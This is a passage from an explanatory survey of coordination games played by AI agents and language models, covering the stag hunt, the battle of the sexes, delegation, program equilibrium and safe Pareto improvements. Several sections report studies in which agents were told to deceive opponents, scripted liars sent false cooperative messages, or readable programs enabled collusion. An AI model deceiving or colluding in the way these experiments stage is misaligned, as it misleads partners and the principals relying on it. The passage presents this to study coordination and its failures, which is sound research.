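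Loss aversion itself was probably not the cause, since it changed at most about 0.4 per cent of choices. More likely, the difference arose because the loss-averse learners also estimated what their partner would do, whereas the ordinary learners tracked only the payoffs from their own actions. The fully informed programs always hunted stag with each other because each was designed to assume that its partner would make the best reply to its choice, so it compared 3 points for joint stag with 1 for joint hare. Stag and hare also had equal expected payoffs when the partner was 50 per cent likely to hunt stag, so neither equilibrium was risk-dominant and small differences in learning could decide the outcome.

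Caution had a clearer effect in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), which varied how risk-averse the learners were. The least cautious pairs hunted stag and earned about 60 points together, while the most cautious hunted hare and earned about 20. When a partner began to behave erratically, the stag hunters' returns fell sharply and the hare hunters' barely changed.

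### Language models that cannot talk

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, gave the four-player game to older Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models and told each model to maximise its own score. Without messages, the cooperation rate was 0 per cent in groups of four different models, as risk dominance predicts, and 52.2 per cent in groups of two same-family pairs. The paired groups averaged 17.9 points over three rounds, compared with 9 for always hunting hare and 30 for always hunting stag, though their results varied widely. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that models from the same family share habits that make coordination easier.

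Ten copies of one small Qwen model did much better in a game that should have been harder. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had them play the ten-player version for 20 rounds. After each round, every agent learned how many had hunted hare. The scoring gave later rounds less weight. A group that always hunted hare would score about 1,540, and one that always hunted stag would score about 2,566. The groups averaged 2,082, even though hunting stag is worth the risk only for an agent that is at least 94 per cent confident that each of the others will do the same.

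Ilami and Heydari then let agents see what particular peers had done in earlier rounds. The average score was 2,408 when every agent observed every other, but there was no significant trend as they added more observation links. Who observed whom made no significant difference either. Agents tended to copy the peers they could see, but they already knew how many had hunted hare. Since the stag hunt needs all ten agents, knowing which ones had hunted hare added little.

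Groups therefore failed when the confidence threshold was 67 per cent and mostly succeeded when it was 94, the opposite of what the thresholds would suggest. Using copies of one model and playing a longer game may have helped the successful groups. The wording of the instructions also differed. Ilami and Heydari told their agents that everyone earns "far more" when the group coordinates on stag. Madmoun and Lahlou called stag the best collective outcome but described hare as "the safe, low-risk outcome" and asked the agents to consider the risk of coordination failure. Neither study varied these features separately, so it isn't clear which mattered.

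### One-word messages

Madmoun and Lahlou also let each agent send the group one word before choosing. Cooperation rose from 0 to 96.7 per cent in the mixed groups and from 52.2 to 100 per cent in the groups of pairs. The agents quickly settled on "stag", which made up 73 per cent of messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" worked less well, perhaps because they don't name an action.

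An agent's message that it will hunt stag isn't binding, but the others have good reasons to believe it. If the agent expects them to trust the message, it does best by hunting stag as it said. And because hunting hare yields 3 whatever the others do, an agent that plans to hunt hare gains nothing by persuading them to hunt stag.

Some stag hunts lack this second safeguard. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), two agents each choose between making a query and working locally. Each gets 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if both work locally. If only one queries, it loses 0.10 and the other gets 0.50. Querying is worthwhile only if an agent is at least 90 per cent confident that its partner will query too. An agent that plans to work locally gets 0.15 more if its partner queries, so it has a reason to promise a query that it won't make.

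Messages can even lower payoffs when cooperating goes against an agent's own interest. Madmoun and Lahlou had four agents play a public-goods game, in which they contribute tokens to a pot that is multiplied and shared equally, and can then pay to punish each other. With a multiplier of 1.6, each token returned only 0.4 to the agent that gave it. Communication raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent but cut average payoffs from 184.4 to 127.5, which they attribute to exploitation and punishment of agents that had signalled cooperation. With a multiplier of 4, each token returned its full value to the giver, so contributing did not reduce the giver's payoff. When the agents could communicate, they all contributed everything, and payoffs rose. Madmoun and Lahlou cite GPT-4o and o1-preview as confirming their stag hunt result, but those models played this second public-goods game, not the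 stag hunt.

### A participant that lies

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) repeated the four-player game with messages over five rounds, with 20 games per condition. With no liar present, all four agents hunted stag in 77 per cent of rounds. The study then replaced one agent with a script that always sent "stag" and always hunted hare. This made success impossible, since it needs all four agents, but showed how the other three reacted.

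| Share of the other agents hunting stag | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liar | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One liar | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two liars | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One agent that lies half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

Against a permanent liar, the best response is to switch to hare and take the 3 points. How quickly agents did so depended on the model. In the main line-up, Mixtral and DeepSeek switched for good after the first betrayal in every game where they weren't the liar. Qwen did so in 2 of 15 games and Llama in 3 of 13. In one game, Qwen noted in the fifth round that a player had repeatedly hunted hare, but took that player's continuing friendly messages as a possible sign of growing trust and hunted stag again. The models that switched averaged 2.42 points a round, and those that kept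 hunting stag averaged 0.45.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, which played in other line-ups, also switched for good in every four-player game. GPT-4o sometimes hunted hare from the start, before anyone had lied. Once, it did so when all the messages said "stag" in some form, citing differences in capitalisation as a possible sign of uncertainty. But in groups of five and six, GPT-4o switched for good in fewer than half of its games, so a label such as "cooperative" may not apply to a model in every group. El Mir and colleagues suggest that training models to be cooperative could make them easier to exploit, but their experiment cannot separate the effect of training from that of model size or design.

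When the liar defected only half the time, the other three agents would have averaged 5 points by always hunting stag, compared with 3 by always hunting hare. They averaged only 2.37 because some kept hunting stag while others gave up. The liar averaged 2.64, which El Mir and colleagues describe as capturing the gains from cooperation. That is misleading, because the liar would have done far better by being honest. Agents in the honest games averaged 8.0. A self-interested agent would not behave this way, so the main danger in this game is a faulty agent or a saboteur.

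Cooperation could also collapse without a liar. El Mir and colleagues arranged four agents in a ring, so that each saw messages only from its two neighbours. All four hunted stag in 5 per cent of rounds when the instructions mentioned this restriction, and in 100 per cent when they didn't, although the same messages were missing. They conclude that knowing about the hidden messages caused the drop. But the first set of instructions also asked "Is it safe to cooperate?", and the second left out the number of players, which could account for part of the difference. Leaving out the number may have had its own effect, because agents that saw every message but weren't told the number of players also reached 100 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the ordinary game.

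### When the rule tolerates a failure

When all four agents must choose stag, any one of them can make the hunt fail. In the main setting of *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) relaxed this rule so that a hunt succeeds if at least three of five agents choose stag. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the small Llama-3.1-8B, with each group made up of copies of one model. The agents chose one after another and could see reports of earlier choices. The simulator secretly reversed some agents' choices, changing both the report that others saw and the action that counted.

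| Agents with reversed choices | Hunts that would have succeeded on the agents' original choices | Hunts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 77.8% | 12.3% |

One corrupted agent did almost no harm. The collapse at higher levels of corruption came largely from the simulator reversing the agents' choices. If everyone chooses stag and the simulator reverses three or more of the choices, at most two stag hunters remain. The agents themselves became only somewhat less willing to hunt stag. Even the second column shows behaviour under corruption, since agents had already seen the altered reports when they chose.

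The agents were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all of those reports were of stag than when none were. Liu and colleagues compared the choices with a simple rule that uses the reports to estimate how likely others are to hunt stag, and chooses stag when that estimate is above the required confidence. Versions of the rule matched 83 to 85 per cent of choices overall, and up to 96 per cent for GPT-5.2, but only about 62 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. This fits the view that the agents' choices depend on what they believe others will do, but it doesn't show that the models calculate anything like the rule.

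Two features of the design made cooperation easier than in the four-player game. First, the instructions told agents to help the group reach the best equilibrium, which is close to telling them to reason as a team. Second, even if each of the other players chooses by coin toss, stag has an average payoff of 2.75 in the three-of-five game, compared with 2 for hare, although Liu and colleagues describe universal hare as risk-dominant.

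The study also provides less evidence about lying than its title suggests. A corrupted agent's report always matched the action that counted, so an agent that believed the reports was correctly informed about what the others had done. Liu and colleagues did not test an agent that reported stag and hunted hare, which would also mislead those choosing after it. But if the other four still hunted stag, they would succeed, whereas in El Mir and colleagues' game a single liar made success impossible.

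## The battle of the sexes: choosing an agent that will not give way

In the battle of the sexes, unlike in a stag hunt, the players prefer different equilibria, so each has a reason to hold out for its own favourite. Suppose two companies are developing a product together, and each company's AI agent must choose platform A or platform B for its half of the work. Company 1 already uses A and company 2 already uses B. The two halves are worthless if they are built on different platforms.

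| Platform choice | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1: B | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

### Insisting and taking turns

To find the mixed equilibrium, let q be the probability that agent 2 chooses A. Agent 1 then averages 10q from choosing A and 7(1 − q) from choosing B. It is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which requires q = 7/17. Agent 2 therefore chooses its favourite, B, with probability 10/17, or about 59 per cent. By the same calculation, agent 1 chooses its favourite, A, with probability 10/17.

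The agents match on A with probability 10/17 × 7/17 and on B with the same probability, so they match 48 per cent of the time and fail to match 52 per cent of the time. Each company expects a payoff of 10 × 7/17, or about 4.1, although it could have had 7 by accepting the other's preferred platform. Bringing the companies' interests closer together would barely reduce the mismatches. If the less favoured platform were worth 9 instead of 7, the agents would still fail to match about half the time.

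If the agents meet repeatedly, they can take turns, choosing A in one round and B in the next. Each company then averages 8.5 a round, or 85 over ten rounds, compared with about 41 over ten rounds in the mixed equilibrium. Turn-taking needs no threats or contracts, because an agent that expects its partner to follow the schedule does best by following it too, even in the last round. But the agents have to start the same schedule, and the payoffs don't determine whose favourite comes first. Agents can sometimes learn a shared schedule. In 2005, *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* described two copies of a general-purpose learning program that learned to alternate.

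### The choice of agent as a game of chicken

A principal may choose an agent for its effect on the other side. Suppose each company can deploy either a stubborn agent, which chooses the company's favourite whatever its partner does, or a flexible one, which finds out what kind of agent it faces and makes the best reply. Two flexible agents take turns or toss a coin, so each company averages 8.5.

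| Choice of agent | Company 2: stubborn | Company 2: flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1: stubborn | 0, 0 | 10, 7 |
| Company 1: flexible | 7, 10 | 8.5, 8.5 |

A stubborn agent wins 10 against a flexible one, but two stubborn agents never match and get nothing. Choosing an agent is therefore a game of chicken, named after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. As with the rival claimants, one side insists and the other yields in each pure equilibrium. The companies' original disagreement becomes one about whose agent will yield.

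The stubborn agent is badly aligned with its principal. Company 1 would rather have 7 than 0, but its agent insists on A even when its partner is certain to choose B. If the agent cares only about choosing A, its individual alignment is 0, the lowest possible score, by the same calculation that gave car 1 a score of 1/3. But against a flexible partner, it gets its principal the best possible outcome. A principal may therefore want an agent that doesn't share its preferences, as long as the other side can see that it doesn't.

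If the companies choose their agents at the same time, there is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each deploys a stubborn agent with probability 3/17, or 18 per cent. Both do so in 3 per cent of cases, and each company's average payoff is 8.2. If two flexible agents can't take turns and average only 4.1, the probability of choosing a stubborn agent rises to 46 per cent, both companies choose one in 21 per cent of cases, and the average payoff falls to 5.4. Making flexible agents better at sharing therefore also makes stubborn agents less attractive to deploy. (When flexible agents average 4.1, the game is no longer strictly chicken, because each company would rather yield to a stubborn agent than have two flexible ones.)

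In Waldner and colleagues' simulations, the fully informed programs that reliably hunted stag acted as if a partner would adapt to them, so in a single round of the battle of the sexes each chose its own favourite. These programs won against every program that learned by trial and error, but when two of them played each other, they got 0.

An agent that shows it will give way can also encourage the other side to hold out. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each built on a simple two-player game. In the chicken scenarios, both sides went straight ahead in 6 per cent of cases. This rose to 26 per cent when the researchers added an exchange of messages to the story and to 38 per cent when they added a binding agreement. The models often went straight after reading that the other party would swerve.

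### Why the other side must see the instructions

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described the use of agents as commitments, which are binding restrictions on one's own later choices that others can observe. He argued that a bargaining agent can help its principal if its instructions are hard to change and the other side can see this. An agent with its own incentives can have the same effect. For example, an insurance company can threaten to fight a small claim in court more credibly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

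John Vickers applied the idea to companies in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985). He showed that an owner who cares only about profit may earn more by hiring a manager who also cares about sales, because a rival that expects this manager to produce a lot will produce less. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price that starts 12 above cost and falls by 1 for every unit either firm sells. The table compares managers who maximise profit with managers who also value each unit sold at an extra 2.4.

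| Owners' profits | Owner 2: profit only | Owner 2: profit and sales |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1: profit only | 16, 16 | 10.2, 17.9 |
| Owner 1: profit and sales | 17.9, 10.2 | 11.5, 11.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The best reply to an aggressive manager is another aggressive manager, so both owners hire one and both lose. But in the platform game, a company that sees the other side has a stubborn agent does better by giving way. The game the agents play therefore determines whether delegation leads to general aggression or to a contest over who yields.

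Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai showed in *Observable Contracts* (1991) that delegation can also support cooperation. In their model, principals publish the contracts under which they pay their agents. A contract might pay a bonus once the principal's payoff reaches a target, so the agent gains nothing by pushing the other side for more. If both companies set a target of 8.5 a round, both agents earn their bonuses by taking turns. At least one agent must fail if both targets are 10, so the principals still have to choose targets that the same deal can meet.

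Secret instructions don't have this effect. Suppose company 1 privately orders its agent to insist on A. Agent 2 can't respond to an order it doesn't know about, so it chooses whatever it would have chosen against an ordinary agent. If agent 2 was going to choose A, company 1 gains nothing from the order. If agent 2 was going to choose B, company 1 gets 0 when it could have gotten 7.

Publishing the order is not enough if company 1 can quietly withdraw it. An opponent that suspects this may hold out too, waiting for the order to change. This is a practical problem with AI agents because an operator can usually rewrite an agent's instructions in seconds. But if agents can reliably read each other's instructions, a principal can instruct its agent to insist against a flexible partner and give way to a stubborn one, which limits the damage when both sides want to be tough.

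### GPT-4 and a partner that takes turns

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4 and four other models, all now old, in 1,224 two-player games of ten rounds each. They scored each model by dividing its total payoff by the most it could have won if both players had tried to maximise that payoff. GPT-4 scored 0.99 in games where both players want the same outcome, 0.87 in games of the prisoner's dilemma type and 0.80 in "biased" games, the family that includes the battle of the sexes. The last score is better than it looks, because even two players who took turns perfectly in the platform game would score 0.85 each, since each would get its favourite outcome half the time.

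A closer study of the battle of the sexes, with the same payoffs of 10, 7 and 0, gave more telling evidence. The models chose between options labelled with neutral letters and were told the results of earlier rounds. GPT-4 did well against a program that always chose the same option, even when that option gave the program 10 points and GPT-4 only 7. It did badly against a program that alternated between the options, a pattern that people often settle into in this game. The program began with the option that favoured GPT-4, but GPT-4 chose that option in all ten rounds, so the two matched in only five. GPT-4 earned 50 points and the program 35. If GPT-4 had followed the pattern, each would have earned 85.

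Stubbornness might have made sense if the partner could have learned to give in. GPT-4 loses 7 points each time it fails to match on the partner's favourite, and gains 3 in each later round in which the partner yields. The partner is due five turns in ten rounds, so insisting raises GPT-4's total only if the partner gives in after the first failure, but GPT-4 kept insisting through five.

Changing the letters, the order of the options or the currency made no difference, and neither did presenting the game as a cooking competition or a joint project. Akata and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could predict the pattern. When asked to predict its partner's next move, it was correct from round 5 onwards, and when it only observed the game, it was correct from round 3.

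Self-interest can't explain this play, although Akata and colleagues describe it as selfish as well as uncoordinated. A selfish player that expects its partner to choose B also chooses B, because a payoff of 7 is better than 0. GPT-4 could predict its partner's move but didn't use the prediction when choosing. Akata and colleagues therefore asked it to predict the move before choosing, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 then began to alternate from round 5. The prompt didn't change the payoffs or the model's goal, which supports the view that GPT-4 had failed to connect its prediction to its choice.

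The method also helped people. In an experiment with 195 participants, each person played ten rounds against either ordinary GPT-4 or the version that predicted first, without being told which kind of partner they had. In the battle of the sexes, people coordinated more often with the predicting version and earned more. They were also more likely to believe they were playing with another person. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly, but participants' scores did not clearly change.

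Prediction is less reliable when both players use it. Suppose the agents have just mismatched, each choosing its own favourite, and each predicts that the other will repeat its choice. Both switch, mismatch again, and can repeat this indefinitely. They need some randomness or a better model of each other to break the cycle. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that predicting and then acting may be enough for agents to settle at some equilibrium, but not to reach a particular cooperative one that depends on future rewards and punishments.

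### Do the models of 2026 still fail?

The GPT-4 result still influences descriptions of what language models can do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, uses it to contrast models' cooperative play in the prisoner's dilemma with their poor coordination. Newer models have played similar games, but it is unclear from the published figures whether they take turns.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, came closest to repeating the test. The 25 models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the payoffs were again 10, 7 and 0, and one of the opponents alternated. However, Affonso reports only one coordination rate per model across six games, including matching pennies, in which one player wins by not matching. The rates range from 0.62 to 0.85, and a model could reach such a rate with or without taking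 turns.

Other repeated games gave mixed results. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found that open-weight models coordinated well in almost every case when they answered directly. When they reasoned first, the second player asserted its own preference more and coordination declined. Prompting GPT-4 to reason about its partner's next move helped it coordinate, but more general reasoning may draw a model's attention to the option it prefers.

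The evidence is better for single encounters, where the agents have no history to draw on. Cobben and colleagues' benchmark includes 141 battle-of-the-sexes scenarios, written as stories from each side's point of view. Across 15 models, two copies of the same model chose the same option in 47 per cent of cases, slightly less often than coin tosses would. Copies of Claude 4.5 Opus matched in 68 per cent of cases, GPT-5.2 in 40 per cent and GPT-5 Nano in 23 per cent. The last rate is low enough to mean that the copies systematically chose differently, as two stubborn agents would.

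In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave copies of 13 models a payoff table and told each copy that its partner was running the same model. On their scale, 1 is the best joint result, 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and −1 is the worst possible result. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0 in nearly all types of game. The battle of the sexes was among GPT-5.6 Luna's weakest games, in which it scored between 0.47 and 0.60. With the platform game's payoffs, such scores would mean matching about 73 to 79 per cent of the time. The small Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88, equivalent to matching about 6 per cent of the time.

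Knowing that the partner is a copy may explain some of the frontier models' success. Two copies that see the same table can match by following any shared rule, such as favouring player 1. Player 2's principal would then get 7 every time, and a score based on joint payoffs would not show this. The shared rule also helps little when the partner comes from a different developer and may follow a different rule.

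### Developers who agree on the goal

Two developers can agree on what a good outcome is and still deploy agents that fail to coordinate with each other. Suppose both want the companies to share equally, and each trains its agent by having it play against copies of itself. Developer 1's agent learns to choose A in odd rounds and B in even rounds, while Developer 2's learns the reverse. Each agent earns 85 points over ten rounds with a copy of itself and passes any test that uses such copies. When the two agents play each other, they choose differently in every round and earn nothing.

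This is the equilibrium selection problem between developers. Both agents play an equilibrium strategy, but the strategies belong to different equilibria. Agreeing to punish unfair behaviour could make matters worse, because each agent might treat the other's schedule as a breach of the agreement. Testing an agent only with copies of itself can hide such problems. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the rate of socially best choices across all their games was on average 6 percentage points lower than when they paired copies of the same model, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

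The prior selection problem concerns the probabilities agents assign before they see any evidence. Suppose some developers can lock an agent permanently onto its favourite option, while others can only pretend to. Agent 2 announces that it will never leave B. If agent 1 gives way, it gets 7. If it holds out, it gets 0 when the lock is real and 10 when the announcement is a bluff, because a bluffing agent eventually yields. Agent 1 should therefore hold out if it thinks the chance of a real lock is below 30 per cent.

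Suppose agent 1's developer set that probability at 10 per cent, while developer 2, who can create a real lock, assumes that everyone sets it at 50 per cent. Developer 2 locks its agent and expects agent 1 to give way. Agent 1 expects a bluff and holds out, so both companies get 0. Neither side reasoned badly given its own prior. With a common prior that both knew about, developer 2 would have predicted the reply and used the lock only if it would work. The agents can't solve this by reporting their probabilities and averaging them, because agent 1 gains by reporting a lower probability than it holds.

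Both problems arguably come from not knowing one's partner, so developers who can talk to each other could remove them by sharing their designs or building one agent for both companies. Competing developers may be unwilling to go that far, but smaller agreements could help, such as adopting a common method for estimating probabilities from evidence that both can see, or letting a mediator choose the agents.

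A rule about who goes first would fix the mismatched schedules. Over an even number of rounds, going first gives neither company an advantage, so the developers would have no reason to dispute the rule. But in a single encounter, the rule would be worth 3 points to the company it favoured.

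## Agents whose instructions the other side can read

A stubborn agent helps its principal only if the other side can see its instructions. When both sides can read each other's instructions, each principal can also make its agent's choice depend on the other agent's instructions. Two self-interested principals can then sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma that their agents play only once.

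### Programs that take programs as input

Suppose two companies each submit a computer program that receives the other program's source code as input and then either cooperates or defects. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs such that neither company would gain by submitting a different one. Such a pair is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which the strategies are programs. The programs must also finish running, but *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows for ones that don't by assigning them a default action, such as defection.

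The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea to a 1984 paper by the economist Preston McAfee. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each company gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. When both companies submit the text-matching program, both cooperate and each gets 3. If company 2 switches to any other program, company 1's program defects, so company 2 gets 2 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are less than 3, and the same holds for company 1, so the pair of programs is a program equilibrium.

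Defecting is still the better reply to any fixed action. But company 2 can't change its program and hold company 1's action fixed, because company 1's program responds to the change.

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since a company facing a program that always defects can do no better than defect. Tennenholtz proved that there are usually many other equilibria. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. Any combination of payoffs the players could reach by choosing independently, whether or not they randomize, is the result of some program equilibrium, provided each player gets at least its threat point.

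In the prisoner's dilemma, company 1 always cooperates in one equilibrium while company 2 cooperates only 80 per cent of the time. Their average payoffs are 2.4 and 3.4, both above the threat point of 2. In the platform game from the previous section, the threat point is about 4.1, so matching on A and matching on B are both equilibrium outcomes. Readable programs can enforce either outcome, but they don't determine which company's favourite platform the two will use.

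### Proofs and simulations instead of exact copies

Text matching is fragile. An extra space or a renamed variable makes two programs different, so both defect and get 2 points each instead of 3. Companies that independently write the same rule in different words will defect against each other, so they have to agree on the exact text in advance. If one of them later updates its program, the two no longer match.

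*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which grew out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead studied programs that use mathematical proofs to decide whether to cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues analyse one such program, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). DupocBot searches all proofs up to a set length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

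Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate if the search is long enough, even though each must first prove that the other cooperates. The explanation is a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says, roughly, that a formal system able to prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. Here X is the statement that both programs cooperate. If a short enough proof of X existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, so X would be true. The system can prove this, so a proof of X exists and both programs find it. A defector can't exploit DupocBot, because there is no valid proof that the defector will cooperate.

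Another approach is to run the other program and copy what it does. Two programs that do this would simulate each other forever, so each one cooperates without simulating with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies the result. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that the chain of simulations between two such programs must eventually reach one that stops, and that the method works even on programs that are hard to interpret. A company that switches to constant defection gets 5 in the 5 per cent of cases where the other program cooperates without simulating and 2 in the rest, an average of 2.15, which is less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. With three players the simple version fails, because each simulation starts almost two new ones on average and their number grows exponentially.

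In practice, an agent may know only which company built the other agent, or how it answers a few test questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this partial knowledge by giving each program probabilities for which program it faces. If these probabilities give no information about the opponent, the game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In their experiments, more transparency increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation in simulated populations where successful programs spread. Duclaux and colleagues treat this as a warning because cooperation in their model represents collusion.

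### Language models that write and read programs

Another party can't easily read a language model's intentions from its weights, but the model can write an ordinary program to play for it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models read and write such programs.

In the reading test, models were given the code of 239 existing strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84 per cent after they scrambled every name in the code. GPT-4o mini improved from 49 to 80 per cent on the original code when asked to reason step by step. These models are old, so current ones probably read code better. But the test covers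 only part of the skill that program equilibrium requires, because every prediction is about play against the same unconditional cooperator. The text-matching program defects against that partner, so it would count as uncooperative here, although it cooperates with its own copy.

In the writing test, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played ten rounds of a game. The agents then saw the opponent's code and the results and rewrote their programs, for ten versions in all. Each program also received the opponent's current code while it ran. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid, gaining 1 point for each coin they take of their own colour and losing 2 when the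 opponent takes one of their coins.

Deceptive agents did not clearly outscore their opponents, and cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types. Programs used the opponent's code most in the first version and much less after that. The agents still reacted to each other, but mostly when rewriting their programs. A GPT-4o judge classed only 9.9 per cent of later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and ended up close to tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

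Tit-for-tat responds to earlier rounds and needs no access to code, so the experiment is better evidence that models can write sensible strategies than that readable code made them cooperate. The evidence for equilibrium is also limited. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which the more successful of the three types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a wholly cooperative population and a wholly deceptive one were both stable, while in the Coin Game the pure score-maximisers took over. The stable populations were tested only against programs written by the other two types, but a program equilibrium has to withstand every possible program.

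*RevengeBench* (2026) can isolate the value of reading an opponent's code. A coding agent repeatedly revises its strategy against a fixed program. The agent knows only the rules in one condition, gets a reconstruction of the opponent's code in another, and gets the actual code in a third. The fixed program can't read the agent's code, so it can't reward cooperation or punish an attack. Being readable gives the program no benefit and may make it easier to beat.

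### Improving on an outcome that nobody can predict

Principals will agree to a deal only if each believes it is better than no deal. This is easy in the prisoner's dilemma, where everyone expects mutual defection, but harder in chicken. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version of chicken in which a player gets 5 for daring while the other swerves, 1 for swerving while the other dares, 3 if both swerve and −9 if both dare. If each principal expects its own agent to dare and the other to swerve, each expects 5. A coin toss to decide who swerves averages 3, so both reject it. At least one of them must be wrong, but each has a reason to claim this expectation even if it doesn't hold it.

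In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) showed how to avoid the disagreement. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off as under the original ones, whichever equilibrium the agents would have played. The principals don't need to predict that equilibrium or assign probabilities to the possible equilibria.

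In the main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each sends a representative, who decides whether to demand or yield the desert and whether to raise an army.

| Demand game | Demand, army | Yield, army | Demand, no army | Yield, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Yield, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
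| Yield, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Arming is better for a country whether or not its opponent is armed. It gets at least −3 instead of −5 against an armed opponent, and at least 5 instead of at most 2 against an unarmed one, so both representatives raise armies. That leaves the four cells in the top left, which form a game of chicken where war breaks out if both demand. In the mixed equilibrium, each demands with probability 1/4, war breaks out one time in 16, and each country averages 0.75.

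The countries can instead tell their representatives to raise no army and to choose only between demanding and yielding. They also tell them to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3 each, although without armies it is really worth 1 each. To the representatives, the new game then has exactly the same payoffs as the armed one:

| What they would have done with armies | Countries' payoffs | Same choices without armies |
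|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Aliceland demands, Bobbesia yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland yields, Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the representatives make the same choices in both games, neither country can end up worse off, and both gain 4 whenever there would have been a war. In the mixed equilibrium, the average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1, but the argument doesn't depend on that equilibrium.

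The false penalty is essential because, if the representatives used the countries' real payoffs in the unarmed game, each would do better by demanding than by yielding, whatever the other did. Both would demand, and each country would get 1. Aliceland would be worse off if the armed game would have given it 2.

The new instructions must also be conditional, because a country that disarms alone gets −5. Oesterheld and Conitzer use the same idea as program equilibrium. Each country instructs its agent to play the unarmed game if the other side's instructions are analogous, and otherwise to demand with an army. A country that departs from these instructions faces an armed demand, and its best response is to yield with an army, which gets it 0. It gains nothing by departing, because 0 is also the lowest real payoff in the unarmed game.

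In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) extend this reasoning to anyone who decides which game others will play. They compare three versions of chicken. They remove an option that no sensible player would choose from the first to get the second, then double each payoff and add 4 to get the third. If neither change affects the players' behaviour, the third game must be better for both players than the first, even if nobody knows how they would play either game.

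Longer chains of this kind can be hard to check. With arbitrary assumptions about how games correspond, deciding whether one game is safely better than another is co-NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in all cases. But for the two natural assumptions used here, about removing inferior options and renaming the rest, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that repeatedly applying a few simple rules efficiently finds every valid conclusion.

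### Promises that the other side can check

Bobbesia can read Aliceland's instructions and still not know whether Alice really treats a harmless clash as a war. Knowing this about an AI agent would require insight into how the model makes its decisions, not just access to its prompt. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) therefore studies promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the parties do.

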